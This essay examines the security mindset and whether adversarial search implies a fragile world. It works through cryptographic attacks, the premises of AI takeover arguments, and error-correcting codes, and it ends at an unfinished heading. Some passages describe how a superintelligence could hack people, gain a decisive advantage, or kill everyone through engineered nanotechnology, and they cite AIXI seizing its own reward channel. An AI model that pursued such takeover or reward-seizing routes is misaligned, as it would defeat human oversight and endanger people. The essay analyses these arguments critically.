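# Security mindset and adversarial search as reasons to expect a fragile world

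## Accidental failure and deliberate attack

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and which assumptions its safety depends on. Computer security professionals use the term for a way of thinking they consider characteristic of their work. Software that has run without trouble for decades can fail at once when a skilled attacker looks for its weak points. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) infer that institutions, infrastructure and human beings would fail in the same way if something sufficiently capable searched for their weak points. Critics reply that the world, unlike a program, is not one engineered system, and that nobody specified what it has to do. Both sides start from the distinction between accidental failure and failure that someone causes on purpose.

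Engineers use "safety" to mean protection against accidental disturbances, such as metal fatigue, storms and typing errors, which occur without regard to what would do the most harm. "Security" means protection against someone who chooses the disturbance. Calling a system "robust" therefore means little unless we specify the class of disturbances. A system is robust to a class of disturbances if it keeps working under them, and fragile to that class if small or easily caused ones make it fail badly. The same system can be robust to one class and fragile to another. For example, a front door may withstand forty years of wind, yet anyone who can pick the lock can open it in a minute.

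### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, 1995) contrasts two machines. Most engineers work with Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The machine is more or less good, the program is probably fairly bad, and nobody chooses where the errors occur. Satan's computer is a network controlled by an opponent who can alter messages at will. It may give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

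They study cryptographic protocols, which are scripted exchanges of two to five messages that let two parties identify each other or agree on a secret key. Even protocols this short can be flawed, and one of their examples is a three-step exchange that Needham himself proposed with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and a new one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Only Alice could have read that number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

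Seventeen years passed before Gavin Lowe pointed out the following attack. Suppose Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on in her name. Bob answers with a message that Charlie cannot read, so Charlie forwards it to Alice. She thinks it is Charlie's reply, decrypts it and sends him the number inside, encrypted for him. Charlie sends the number to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to John Conway's recipe for beating a grandmaster at postal chess: play two grandmasters at once and relay the moves between them. The fix is to name the parties explicitly in the messages.

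No amount of line noise would produce that sequence of events. The protocol could have run for all seventeen years on Murphy's computer without trouble, and that record would have been almost no evidence of how it would fare on Satan's. Denning and Sacco published another protocol in 1982 with a flaw that nobody noticed until 1994, when Martín Abadi saw that the recipient of a message can use it to impersonate the sender.

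A cruder case from the same paper illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to keep working overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it wrote each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number beside it. A criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that, without breaking the encryption, he could put a stranger's account number on his own card and withdraw the stranger's money with his own PIN. The missing tie was a vulnerability, a property of a system that lets someone cause an outcome its designers or users meant to prevent. His method, which he taught to other criminals, was an exploit, a worked-out way of using a vulnerability. The strip was part of the bank's attack surface, all the points at which an outsider can act on a system. Judging the withdrawal a failure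 requires a specification, a statement of what the system should do.

Although the specification here is too obvious to need stating, Anderson and Needham think designers go wrong mainly by leaving such things unstated. Their central rule, the "explicitness principle", asks designers to state their goals and starting assumptions. They also qualify their image of the attacker as a devil. Surveys of banking systems and utility meters found that the great majority of actual security failures came from opportunists who exploited blunders in design and management, and hardly any came from direct attacks on the cipher. Such attackers have to look for flaws, but they don't need to be brilliant. For example, one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of credit on a token but not the tariff code, so a forged tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour kept the meter running almost forever.

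### Thinking about how things fail

*The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, gives the standard description of the habit of mind that Satan's computer demands. It begins with a toy ant farm that came with a card the buyer could fill in to have ants mailed. A friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card. Another example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's idea was to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. In a third example, a student at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, then asked who else could have done so.

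All of these arrangements work well for the customers their designers had in mind. Schneier argues that good engineering involves thinking about how to make things work, while security involves thinking about how to make them fail. He thinks the designers of voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols are too busy with the first to attempt the second.

Misdirected ants do little damage, but Ed Felten (2008), in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, explains that security people dislike even harmless anomalies because a clever adversary can combine several of them into something dangerous. In his example, companies that wanted no replies to their automatic emails used a made-up sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control, presumably expecting any replies to vanish. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive everything that people and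 mail servers sent back to it, including bank account statements and site information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by thinking hard about what traffic might flow to the address, but only if the person doing the thinking was clever enough. Deciding that no good would come of pointing mail at a stranger's domain, and stopping, would have worked regardless.

Engineers who read these essays objected, with some justification, that they think about failure all the time. Pat Cahalan, replying under Schneier's essay, agreed, but said that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as floods, lightning and excess load, whereas security people study failures that an intelligent agent causes on purpose. He added that unintelligent failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice one should often listen to the engineer first.

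An engineer's estimate of how likely a program is to fail by chance does not hold when an attacker chooses the inputs, even though the program is the same. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for software developers, notes that a flaw with a one in a billion chance of occurring at random might look irrelevant, but an attacker can create the exact conditions that trigger it. A commenter on Felten's post gave an example. Some file formats mark the start and end of an attachment with a random 32-byte string, and the program assumes that this string never appears inside the attachment. That assumption is safe if only chance is involved. But if the program builds the string from the machine's identifier, the time of day and a counter, someone who knows these can predict the string and plant it in a file. By the commenter's rough figures, this raises the odds of a collision from one in 2^192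 to one in a hundred or better.

### Blocking attacks and removing assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that imagining attacks is the easier half of the skill. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) calls it "ordinary paranoia" to imagine an attack and then add a defence against it. The deeper skill is to guard against mistakes in one's own assumptions. He says that the division into two levels is his own, though Felten's advice to stop using the address, however harmless it looks, is clearly an example of the deeper skill.

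A file of usernames and passwords illustrates the distinction. An ordinary paranoid foresees that a thief may try to read the file, so he stores it in a specially protected part of the disk or, better, encrypts it. But the computer has to check passwords, so it must store the decryption key somewhere, and the thief can try to steal the key. The paranoid then hides the key in a different place, guarded by separate code. By the same reasoning, he could encrypt that key too, and then the next one, until there were seven keys in seven places.

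A thief who has read the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, bypassing the file system, and the other six keys are on the same disk. If he has a one in ten chance of getting any given key, his chance of getting all seven is therefore close to one in ten. It would be one in ten million if the thefts were independent. This is a correlated failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a cause. Each new hiding place also adds code, and the code that guards the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the thief in.

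The better solution is for the computer to store only a one-way hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the machine hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who steals the file obtains nothing that the login screen will accept, so the system's safety no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file. Yudkowsky calls the reasoning for why a system is safe its "safety-story" and wants it to contain as few assumptions as possible. He acknowledges that hashing leaves other risks. A user may choose "password" as her password, or an intruder may read it from memory just after she has typed it. Protecting the file remains sensible as a second line of defence, in case someone has secretly broken the hash.

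Cryptosmith's (2019) notes on the history of passwords trace the earliest known description of a one-way hash to a book on timesharing by Maurice Wilkes. Wilkes credited the idea to Roger Needham, who later co-wrote "Programming Satan's Computer".

### Whether this is one skill, and whether people can learn it

Schneier suspected that the mindset is far harder to teach than security knowledge, and Yudkowsky suggests that many people may be unable to learn its deeper half. Others doubt that telling people to think like an attacker helps. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), Adam Shostack objects that most people don't know what attackers care about or how they spend their days. He compares the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef when they have never planned a menu or cooked a hundred dinners in an hour.

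John Kelsey defended the slogan in a reply. As a consultant, he had often found major problems by sitting down with a system's designer and asking why he could not do this or that. The designers usually had all the information they needed to find these attacks, but had missed them because they were looking for reasons why the system was secure. Kelsey also thought that a taste for breaking things is a talent that training can develop but probably not create, though he admitted that he had no data for this. In his follow-up, *The Discipline of "think like an attacker"* (2008), Shostack accepted the goal but disputed the method, arguing that years of telling people to think like attackers had not helped. He thought security analysis could be taught, and preferred to have engineers draw a diagram of their system and go through it element by element with STRIDE, a checklist of types of threat.

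Colin Percival, a programmer with a doctorate and a background in mathematics, disagreed with Schneier more flatly. In *Security is Mathematics* (2008), he argued that university mathematics departments have taught this way of thinking for centuries. A proof that overlooks one case is wrong, he said, and most security problems arise from cases that software overlooks, such as an exceptionally large input or a connection that closes at exactly the wrong moment. Cahalan again had a fair answer, that most real security systems, unlike most mathematical ones, are not closed. An attacker may well do something that the axioms leave out, and a mathematician is liable to respond at first by calling this cheating.

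There is little systematic evidence on the security mindset, so the case that it is a rare and separate faculty is weak. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) found that the term has no common definition. They interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals and distinguished three connected activities, which are monitoring for anomalies, investigating them, and evaluating whether the resulting flaws matter. But they chose people who already strongly identified as having the mindset, so the interviews describe how such people see themselves and don't show whether other engineers think differently. Kelsey's experience supports the more modest claim that competent designers leave flaws that anyone who goes looking can see, even when the designers know everything required to find them.

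### A discipline and a forecast

For people who build things, the security mindset is a discipline of removing assumptions where they can. The discipline is sound even without an estimate of how many attackers exist or how clever they are. A designer who stores password hashes instead of passwords loses very little if no thief ever comes. Yudkowsky applies the same discipline to AI. He argues that a developer who worries that a system might improve itself too fast overnight should, instead of guessing the speed, have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer has checked the progress.

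The same idea also serves as a reason to expect the world to be fragile, and this second use is disputed. It relies on a remark in the dialogue that attackers are dangerous less because they are hostile than because they optimize. An optimizer, which could be a person, an evolutionary algorithm or an AI system, searches through options and selects those that score well on some goal. A one-kilobyte input to a program has so many possible values that harmful ones can be plentiful and still never turn up by chance, while a search that selects for them may find them quickly. If human institutions and minds resemble software in this respect, we can infer little from their long survival of accidents about what a strong optimizer could do to them.

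Expecting a fragile world requires much more than practicing the security mindset does. A designer can drop an assumption simply because she would rather not depend on it, even if she doesn't think it is false. Someone who forecasts that the world will break has to believe that the weaknesses exist and that a search could find them.

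## The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky gives numbers for the one-kilobyte input in a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. Suppose that 10^100 of them make the system do something its designer did not intend. That is far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, but only one input in 10^2,300. A system that had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang would have processed fewer than 10^27, and the chance that any of them was bad is below one in 10^2,273. But someone who understands the system may find a bad input quickly.

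Getting from this example to a prediction about the world takes six premises. Yudkowsky does not list them this way, but all six appear in his writings.

1. Existence: systems that survive chance still have states that break them.
2. Search: a capable optimizer finds those states.
3. Aim: its goals lead it to use them.
4. Transfer: the world resembles such systems.
5. Time: the optimizer acts before anyone repairs the weakness.
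6. Scale: the damage adds up to a worldwide catastrophe.

The premises Existence and Search are nearly enough to support the evidential claim, that surviving accidents is weak evidence of surviving a capable search for weaknesses. The stronger claim, the forecast, is that a sufficiently capable optimizer could cause a worldwide catastrophe by exploiting the world's weaknesses. The forecast needs all six premises, so a person can consistently accept the evidential claim and reject the forecast.

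### Bad states, and how anyone finds them

Ordinary testing gives one reason to believe the premise of existence. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the dialogue, Yudkowsky describes developers who fix every bug that shows up often enough to trouble their users, then ship the product with holes that appear only under "adverse optimization pressure". This testing removes the bad states that chance reaches often, so the product runs smoothly whether or not rarer ones remain.

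Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online AI alignment reference that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2017, gives a more abstract reason. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands up. A security designer has to find one that defeats every attack within her opponents' reach, which adds a "for all" to the bridge builder's "there is". The article compares the two problems, as a metaphor, to two levels of the arithmetic hierarchy, which logicians use to classify statements by how they alternate "there is" and "for all". Because one successful attack is enough to refute a design, and no list of failed attacks fully proves it secure, cryptographers presume that a new scheme is flawed until it has survived a sustained attack. A bridge that competent engineers designed in good faith, by contrast, will probably stand.

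Still, some systems have no bad states of the relevant kind, and Yudkowsky accepts that an attacker's superior intelligence would not matter against them. But knowing that a system is of this kind is hard, because a proof covers only what it mentions. The imaginary builder in the Arbital article puts a password-checking program in a fortress and proves mathematically that it replies only "Yep" or "Nope", and never "Yep" to a wrong password. His proof is correct but does not cover the timing of the replies. The program compares the passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can try each possible first character many times to average out network delays, keep the one with the slowest replies, and move on to the second character.

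With 95 printable characters to choose from, there are more than 10^39 possible passwords of 20 characters. The attacker has to distinguish only 95 candidates at each of the 20 positions, or 1,900 in all, because the program's delays show when a guess is closer to the password. Without those clues, he would have to guess whole passwords at random.

The premise that bad states exist is therefore separate from the premise that a search can find them. In the password example, the one-way hash has abundant bad states, but nobody can find them. With a 256-bit output, about one input in 10^77 produces any given stored value, so more than 10^2,300 of the possible one-kilobyte inputs would match it. These are vastly more common than the bad inputs in Yudkowsky's example. Yet if the hash is sound and the user chose a long random password, nobody knows a method much better than trying some 10^77 inputs.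 What a searcher can find depends on how much the system's structure reveals about where the bad states are, and the number of bad states is a poor guide to that.

### What a clean record is worth

By Bayes' rule, a clean record on random inputs can be very weak evidence that a system has no bad inputs. Suppose a system has handled a billion random inputs without failing, and we are considering two hypotheses, that none of its inputs are bad and that a fraction 10^-12 of them are. The clean record was certain under the first hypothesis and had a probability of (1 − 10^-12)^(10^9), or about 0.999, under the second. It should therefore multiply our odds in favor of "no bad inputs" by 1/0.999, or about 1.001. Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that the system has no bad inputs at 50.025 percent.

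Now suppose that ten people attack the system independently, each with an even chance of success if a flaw exists, and all ten fail. If there is a flaw, the chance of this is 1 in 1,024 (2^10), so their failure favours "no bad inputs" by a factor of about 1,000. The person who began with even odds should now be 99.9 percent confident that there are none. Random testing would need about seven trillion clean trials to justify the same confidence.

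A security specialist would probably not begin with even odds. If she starts with odds of 99 to 1 that a new system has a flaw, the ten failed attacks raise her confidence that it is sound to about 91 percent, and the billion random trials leave that confidence at 1 percent.

The factor of 1,000 depends heavily on who the attackers are. If each attacker would succeed with probability q if a flaw existed, k independent failures give a factor of 1/(1 − q)^k. Ten clumsy attackers with a one in a hundred chance each give a factor of only about 1.1. Ten skilled attackers who all try the same trick give little more than the factor of 2 that one of them would give. If only something cleverer than any human could find the flaw, q is close to zero for every human attacker, so humanity's record of surviving its own attackers is limited evidence against such flaws.

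The clean record is still excellent evidence about the kind of disturbances that produced it. If the system failed on three in every billion random inputs, we would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing no failure, so an engineer can be fairly confident that accidental failures are rarer than that.

Failing to find a flaw is also no evidence that the system is fragile, since a likelihood ratio of 1.001 very slightly favors soundness. If the evidential claim is right, we lose a reason for confidence and are left with whatever odds we had before. In software, those odds come from long experience of people looking for flaws and finding them. Anyone who forecasts a fragile world needs some other reason to think that the world as a whole has the kind of weaknesses the forecast requires.

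### From a program to the world

Cryptographers can take the premise of aim for granted, since thieves and spies exist. For an AI system, someone has to show that its goals would lead it to use the weaknesses it finds. The system need not be malicious, but its goals must rank some outcome it can reach through a weakness above any it could reach without one. One example in the Arbital article is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence, which chooses the actions that bring it the most reward through a channel. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control this channel and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing the channel.

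AIXI pursues exactly the goal its designer wrote down. A critic who commented beneath the article distinguished this from the worry that developers might optimize a system for one thing and get one that pursues another. He found it "pretty defensible" to assume, as a precaution, that a maximizer might maximize very well. He found it considerably more speculative to assume that any impressive use of gradient descent, the standard way to train AI systems, may produce a malicious superintelligence, and said that the article did not defend this. Yudkowsky replied that this is what happens by default, citing evolution: natural selection optimized humans for leaving descendants, and we ended up with no explicit drive to maximize our genetic fitness. This one case shows that such a divergence can happen but not how often it does, particularly when developers, unlike natural selection, can examine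 the result and train it again.

The premise of transfer holds only if minds, markets and institutions have something like rare inputs that produce outcomes nobody intended. Yudkowsky's argument on this point rests mostly on our ignorance of the brain, and the Arbital article describes human brains as "poorly-understood systems with no security guarantees". He expands on this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. He mentions optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis, and compares us to people of the thirteenth century looking at the plans for an air conditioner. They could not tell why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics unknown to them. He grants that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, where there is nothing left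 to discover.

The lack of a guarantee does not show that there is a flaw. Optical illusions make people misjudge the length of a line, but that is a much smaller error than handing over the keys to a bank.

A searcher also gets much less practice on the world than on a program, where the password attacker could send a million guesses. AlphaZero, Yudkowsky's example of how fast a machine can overtake humans, surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, but losing a game of Go does no harm. He points out in MIRI's list that nobody could sustain a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's AI chips, "because people will notice". He is writing there about an AI whose developers want it to prevent a catastrophe, but an AI that attacked the world would face the same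 shortage of practice. His answer is that a mind much smarter than ours would learn from much less evidence. Readers who think that knowledge of complicated things comes mostly from trial and error will therefore doubt the premises of search and transfer together.

The premise of time holds if the optimizer does irreparable damage faster than people can notice the weakness and repair it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) is Yudkowsky's most recent case for expecting no second chance with artificial superintelligence (ASI). One of his examples is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that, the lander could receive nothing, including an update to undo the mistake.

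Another example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications of the 1930s. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes because they expected the forest to delay a German army for at least three days, and probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through too fast for that, and France fell before it could use what it had learned.

Some replies to the essay cited earlier objections. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that experiments and repeated attempts would teach researchers a great deal about alignment, and Joe Carlsmith had written that people still get to learn from failures that do not kill everyone. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had never denied this but doubts that we would learn enough. Several participants concluded that the disagreement is about how much people will learn from weaker AI systems before a strong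 one exists, which the examples of Mars and the Ardennes cannot settle.

Another reply noted that the German plan was also a single attempt, and that it worked. An optimizer that attacks the world may be in the German position or the French one. It too would be doing something for the first time, and if it failed partway, people would know. The gap between weak and strong systems may also be long. A comment on *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, argues that if AI systems about as good as humans exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a world crucially different from ours.

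The remaining premise is scale. Most exploits do limited damage; the thief with the card-encoding machine, for example, robbed the customers of one bank. A worldwide catastrophe requires correlated failure, and the arithmetic is that of the seven encryption keys in reverse. Suppose humanity consisted of a hundred communities and an attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If their fates were independent, the chance that all hundred fell would be about 0.6 percent. If they all depended on the same weakness, it would be close to 95 percent. The forecast is therefore much more plausible for weaknesses that everybody shares, such as human biology or very widely used software, than for a large collection of local ones. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, Schneier makes a version of this claim that does not depend on AI, arguing that attack technologies develop faster than defensive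 ones until a small group of people can irrecoverably destroy the species.

### Who makes the forecast, and how far they go

Because the forecast depends on every premise, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the forecast about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, the forecast gets about 74 percent, and at 50 percent each, less than 2 percent. The assumption that the earlier premises hold matters because an optimizer good enough to find weaknesses that humans have missed would probably also act quickly and know which weaknesses everyone shares. Anyone who accepts a strong form of the search premise should therefore raise their estimates for the time and scale premises.

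The Arbital article makes strong claims about search and transfer but says little about time or scale. It distinguishes security that stops your little brother from reading your files, security that stops major governments, and "security that prevents superintelligences from getting what they want", and calls the last unobtainable. It also calls it "extremely likely" that any superhuman adversary able to show information to humans could hack them. But the surrounding text is more hesitant. It says "it's possible we just can't have" such security, and suggests that a machine allowed to emit only twenty bits, at fixed times, might come closer to it. The article advises designers never to build an AI they would have to outwit, which is sensible even if they would be far from certain to lose.

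In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling dead "within the same second". He gives a scenario as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. The AI emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory. The factory builds self-replicating machines that spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at a set time.

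Only the early steps of this scenario exploit security weaknesses, namely firms that fill such orders and a person who will mix chemicals for a stranger. The killing relies on a new technology. Whether anyone could build it depends on chemistry and engineering, and the one-kilobyte example does not show that they could. Yudkowsky attributes "practically all of the real lethality" to the need to get the first dangerous system right, which is a claim about time. He does not claim that anything on the list is impossible in principle, and he thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He predicts that, with the techniques they actually have, they will not solve it on the first critical try.

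*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states its forecast as a conditional in its title. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how it could threaten us from inside a computer, and whether it would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage, according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website. These questions correspond to the premises of search, transfer and time. The tenth chapter, "A Cursed Problem", covers the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence, which bears on the premise of aim. The site's *Resources for Chapter 10* calls this "a very difficult challenge" without calling it hopeless. In his review, Steven Adler stresses that the argument concerns a superintelligence built with methods similar to today's, and that Yudkowsky and Soares believe humanity could solve alignment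 with enough iteration.

Other writers reach a similar conclusion without relying much on fragility. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes the standard argument, in which a superintelligence hacks software across the world and manipulates human psychology, and then argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without such superhuman abilities. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* criticizes a version of the case that allows for either rapid destruction or a gradual loss of control, as AI systems with bad goals accumulate power and resources. A gradual takeover would not require finding a rare state that breaks the world, so refuting the argument from fragility would not rule it out.

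## How far the worst case lies from the typical case

Of the six premises, existence and search are the easiest to test with mathematics and experiments. Both depend on how far a system's worst case (its behaviour on the most damaging input available) lies from its typical case (its behaviour on inputs drawn at random). Researchers have calculated that distance exactly for some systems and measured it in others. In some systems a defender can make up for it by buying 50% more machines, while in others no budget is large enough.

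The Arbital article gives the general reason for this distance, which is that a builder needs only one working design, while a defender's design has to withstand every available attack. Suppose a builder tries ten designs, each with an even chance of standing up. At least one will stand 99.9 percent of the time. If a defender's design faces 300 separate attacks and blocks each with a probability of 99 percent, it survives all of them only about 5 percent of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the attacks as independent, when one good decision, such as storing hashes instead of passwords, can block many of them together. Still, more attempts make a builder more likely to succeed and a defender more likely to fail.

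### What partial answers do for a search

A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10^10 combinations. If a thief's only information is whether the lock opens on each try, he may have to try all ten billion, which takes about 317 years at one try per second. If each dial also clicks when it reaches its correct digit, he needs at most ten tries per dial, or 100 in all, which takes less than two minutes.

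The two locks have the same number of combinations and the thief is equally clever with both, but he learns more from failing on the clicking lock. A wrong first digit there rules out a billion combinations, while a failed try on the silent lock rules out only one.

Many locks fall between these two cases. If the lock clicks only when a neighbouring pair of digits is right, the thief needs at most 5 × 100 = 500 tries. If it clicks only when five digits are right, he needs up to 200,000, a little over two days' work. In general, if the lock confirms b digits at a time, he needs up to (10/b) × 10^b tries, so the total depends mainly on the largest group of digits he has to guess without feedback. An eleventh dial would add ten tries to the lock that clicks for each correct digit and ninety billion to the silent one.

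The password checker that stopped at the first wrong character gave away information the way a clicking lock does. Its designer could have prevented this by having the program compare every character before replying. He could also have limited the number of tries. Five guesses at a ten-digit lock that doesn't click have a one in two billion chance of opening it.

Intelligence still matters, mostly because a more intelligent attacker may notice partial feedback that others have missed, as the first person to infer a secret from a system's reply times did. An attacker may also study a copy of the target in advance, as a thief might buy the same model of lock and take it apart at home. The premise that adversaries can find weaknesses by searching is therefore most plausible for those that give partial answers or that someone can study offline. A salesman can tell from a customer's face whether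 his pitch is working, but someone planning to bring down a national power grid gets fewer such hints.

### What an adversary costs

Error-correcting codes allow an exact comparison, because mathematicians have studied the same codes against random noise and against an adversary. A code turns each message into a longer string of bits, so that the receiver can recover the message even if some bits flip on the way. The rate of the code is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. In Claude Shannon's model, each bit flips independently with probability p, and the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible is 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.25 this is about 0.189, so a long enough block can carry about 189 message bits per thousand even though about a quarter of the bits arrive wrong.

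Richard Hamming's model lets an adversary choose which bits to flip, up to a fixed limit. If the adversary can flip a quarter of them, no code with a positive rate can guarantee that the receiver recovers the message. Suppose blocks are 1,000 bits long and two codewords differ in 500 places. The adversary can flip 250 of those places, which leaves a word halfway between the two, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender meant. To guarantee recovery, every pair of codewords must therefore differ in at least 501 places.

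Very few strings can be that far apart. If there are M codewords, the number of pairs that differ at any one of the 1,000 places is largest when half the codewords have a 0 there and half have a 1, which makes M²/4 pairs. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in total, so the average distance between codewords is at most 500 × M/(M − 1). This average can reach 501 only if M is at most 501. The sender therefore has at most 501 messages to choose from, or less than 9 bits of information, compared with about 189 bits when the flips are random. With blocks of a million bits, the same argument gives at most 19 bits, compared with about 189,000.

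The patterns of flips that do this damage are rare. *Binary code rate bounds via classical–quantum channels* (2026) notes that some patterns of a given size may be impossible to decode even when random flips of that size are usually harmless. The same contrast appears in Reed–Solomon codes, a widely used family with alphabets larger than 0 and 1. *Two Theorems in List Decoding* (2010) cites a proof that random errors in these codes almost always leave only one candidate message until their number approaches the distance between codewords. Worst-case errors can defeat the receiver at half that distance. A user who tested such a code only with random noise could easily overestimate its tolerance for adversarial errors by a factor of about two.

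But the loss is total only past a certain fraction of flipped bits. If the adversary may flip 10 percent of the bits, some codes still guarantee recovery at a rate of about 0.28, compared with 0.53 for random flips. Even at 25 percent, the defender can regain nearly all of the lost rate through list decoding, in which the receiver accepts a short list of possible messages that is certain to include the right one. *Exponential decay of intersection volume with applications on list-decodability* (2021) shows that codes exist with a rate within ε of Shannon's limit and a list of about 1/ε messages. At 25 percent, for example, lowering the rate from Shannon's limit of 0.19 to 0.14 keeps the list to about twenty messages.

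Venkatesan Guruswami and Atri Rudra achieved something similar with codes that people can build. In *Error Correction Up to the Information-Theoretic Limit*, they describe list-decoding codes that need only about 20 percent redundant symbols to correct worst-case errors in 20 percent of the symbols, and no code could need fewer.

The defender's other remedy is a secret random key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender uses it to shuffle the bits and add a random pattern to them. The adversary still chooses which positions to flip, but he doesn't know which bit is where, so his choices are no better than chance. *Optimal-Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (2010) describes this method, which brings the rate back up to nearly Shannon's limit. It also reports, from earlier work, that a short secret is enough against any adversary with realistic computing power.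 Much of an attacker's advantage comes from moving second, after he has seen the design, and a secret removes part of that advantage.

Guarding against the worst case takes fewer resources in groups of computers that must agree with each other. A bank, for example, may keep copies of its accounts on several machines, which have to agree on the order of transactions even if some of them fail. If up to f machines may crash, and messages may be delayed unpredictably, the bank needs 2f + 1 machines. It cannot wait for all of them to reply, because those that haven't replied may have crashed, so f + 1 replies must be enough to settle a transaction. Any two groups of f + 1 share at least one machine, whose record prevents contradictory decisions.

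If the f faulty machines may be malicious, two groups need more than one machine in common, because a single shared machine could give each group a different answer. Without further assumptions, the bank needs 3f + 1 machines and must wait for 2f + 1 replies. Any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 machines, so at least one shared machine is honest. To tolerate ten faults, the bank needs 21 machines if faulty machines can only crash and 31 if they may be malicious. For any number of faults, tolerating malice takes less than 50 percent more machines than tolerating crashes.

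The theorem's guarantee depends only on the number of faulty machines, regardless of how they became faulty. If all 31 run the same program, one exploit may compromise all of them, and a guarantee that covers only ten would not apply. The scale premise depends on this kind of correlated failure.

In cryptography, as with the silent lock, a little more work for the defender can mean vastly more for the attacker. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. With the widely used AES cipher, moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one means scrambling the data in fourteen rounds instead of ten, which is about 40 percent more work for the user. The longer key multiplies the work of an attacker who tries every key by 3.4 × 10^38.

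The advantage lasts only as long as the attacker has no shortcut, and designers are poor judges of whether one exists. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher at college in the early 1970s that he thought even government agencies could not break. Years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks, as a simple homework exercise in code-breaking.

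Making a cipher more complicated can even create the shortcut. The Arbital article gives the example of the German Enigma machine, which gained an extra wheel, the reflector, in 1926. The reflector sent each letter back through the other wheels, which looked like additional protection, but it also meant that the machine never encrypted a letter as itself. A code-breaker who guesses that a message contains a particular 20-letter phrase can slide the phrase along the encrypted text and reject every position where any letter matches the one below it. With random text, this eliminates about 54 percent of the positions, and she doesn't need to know anything about the wheels to do it.

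Cryptographers responded by preferring schemes simple enough to support mathematical arguments, though those arguments usually fall short of proof. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, but nobody has proved that an ordinary computer needs exponential time to do this. A large enough quantum computer would not need exponential time. Attackers can also bypass the mathematics, and often the best way to get a password is to telephone someone and pretend to be from the IT department.

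Codes, groups of computers and ciphers all have a stated limit on what the adversary can do, such as flipping a quarter of the bits, controlling f machines, or performing some number of calculations. Within such a limit, protecting against the worst case takes a definite amount of extra resources, which the defender can often supply. Someone who argues that the whole world is fragile could fairly reply that nobody has stated such a limit for the world. But without one, these theorems cannot support the forecast of fragility either.

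### Why errors lie so close to ordinary pictures

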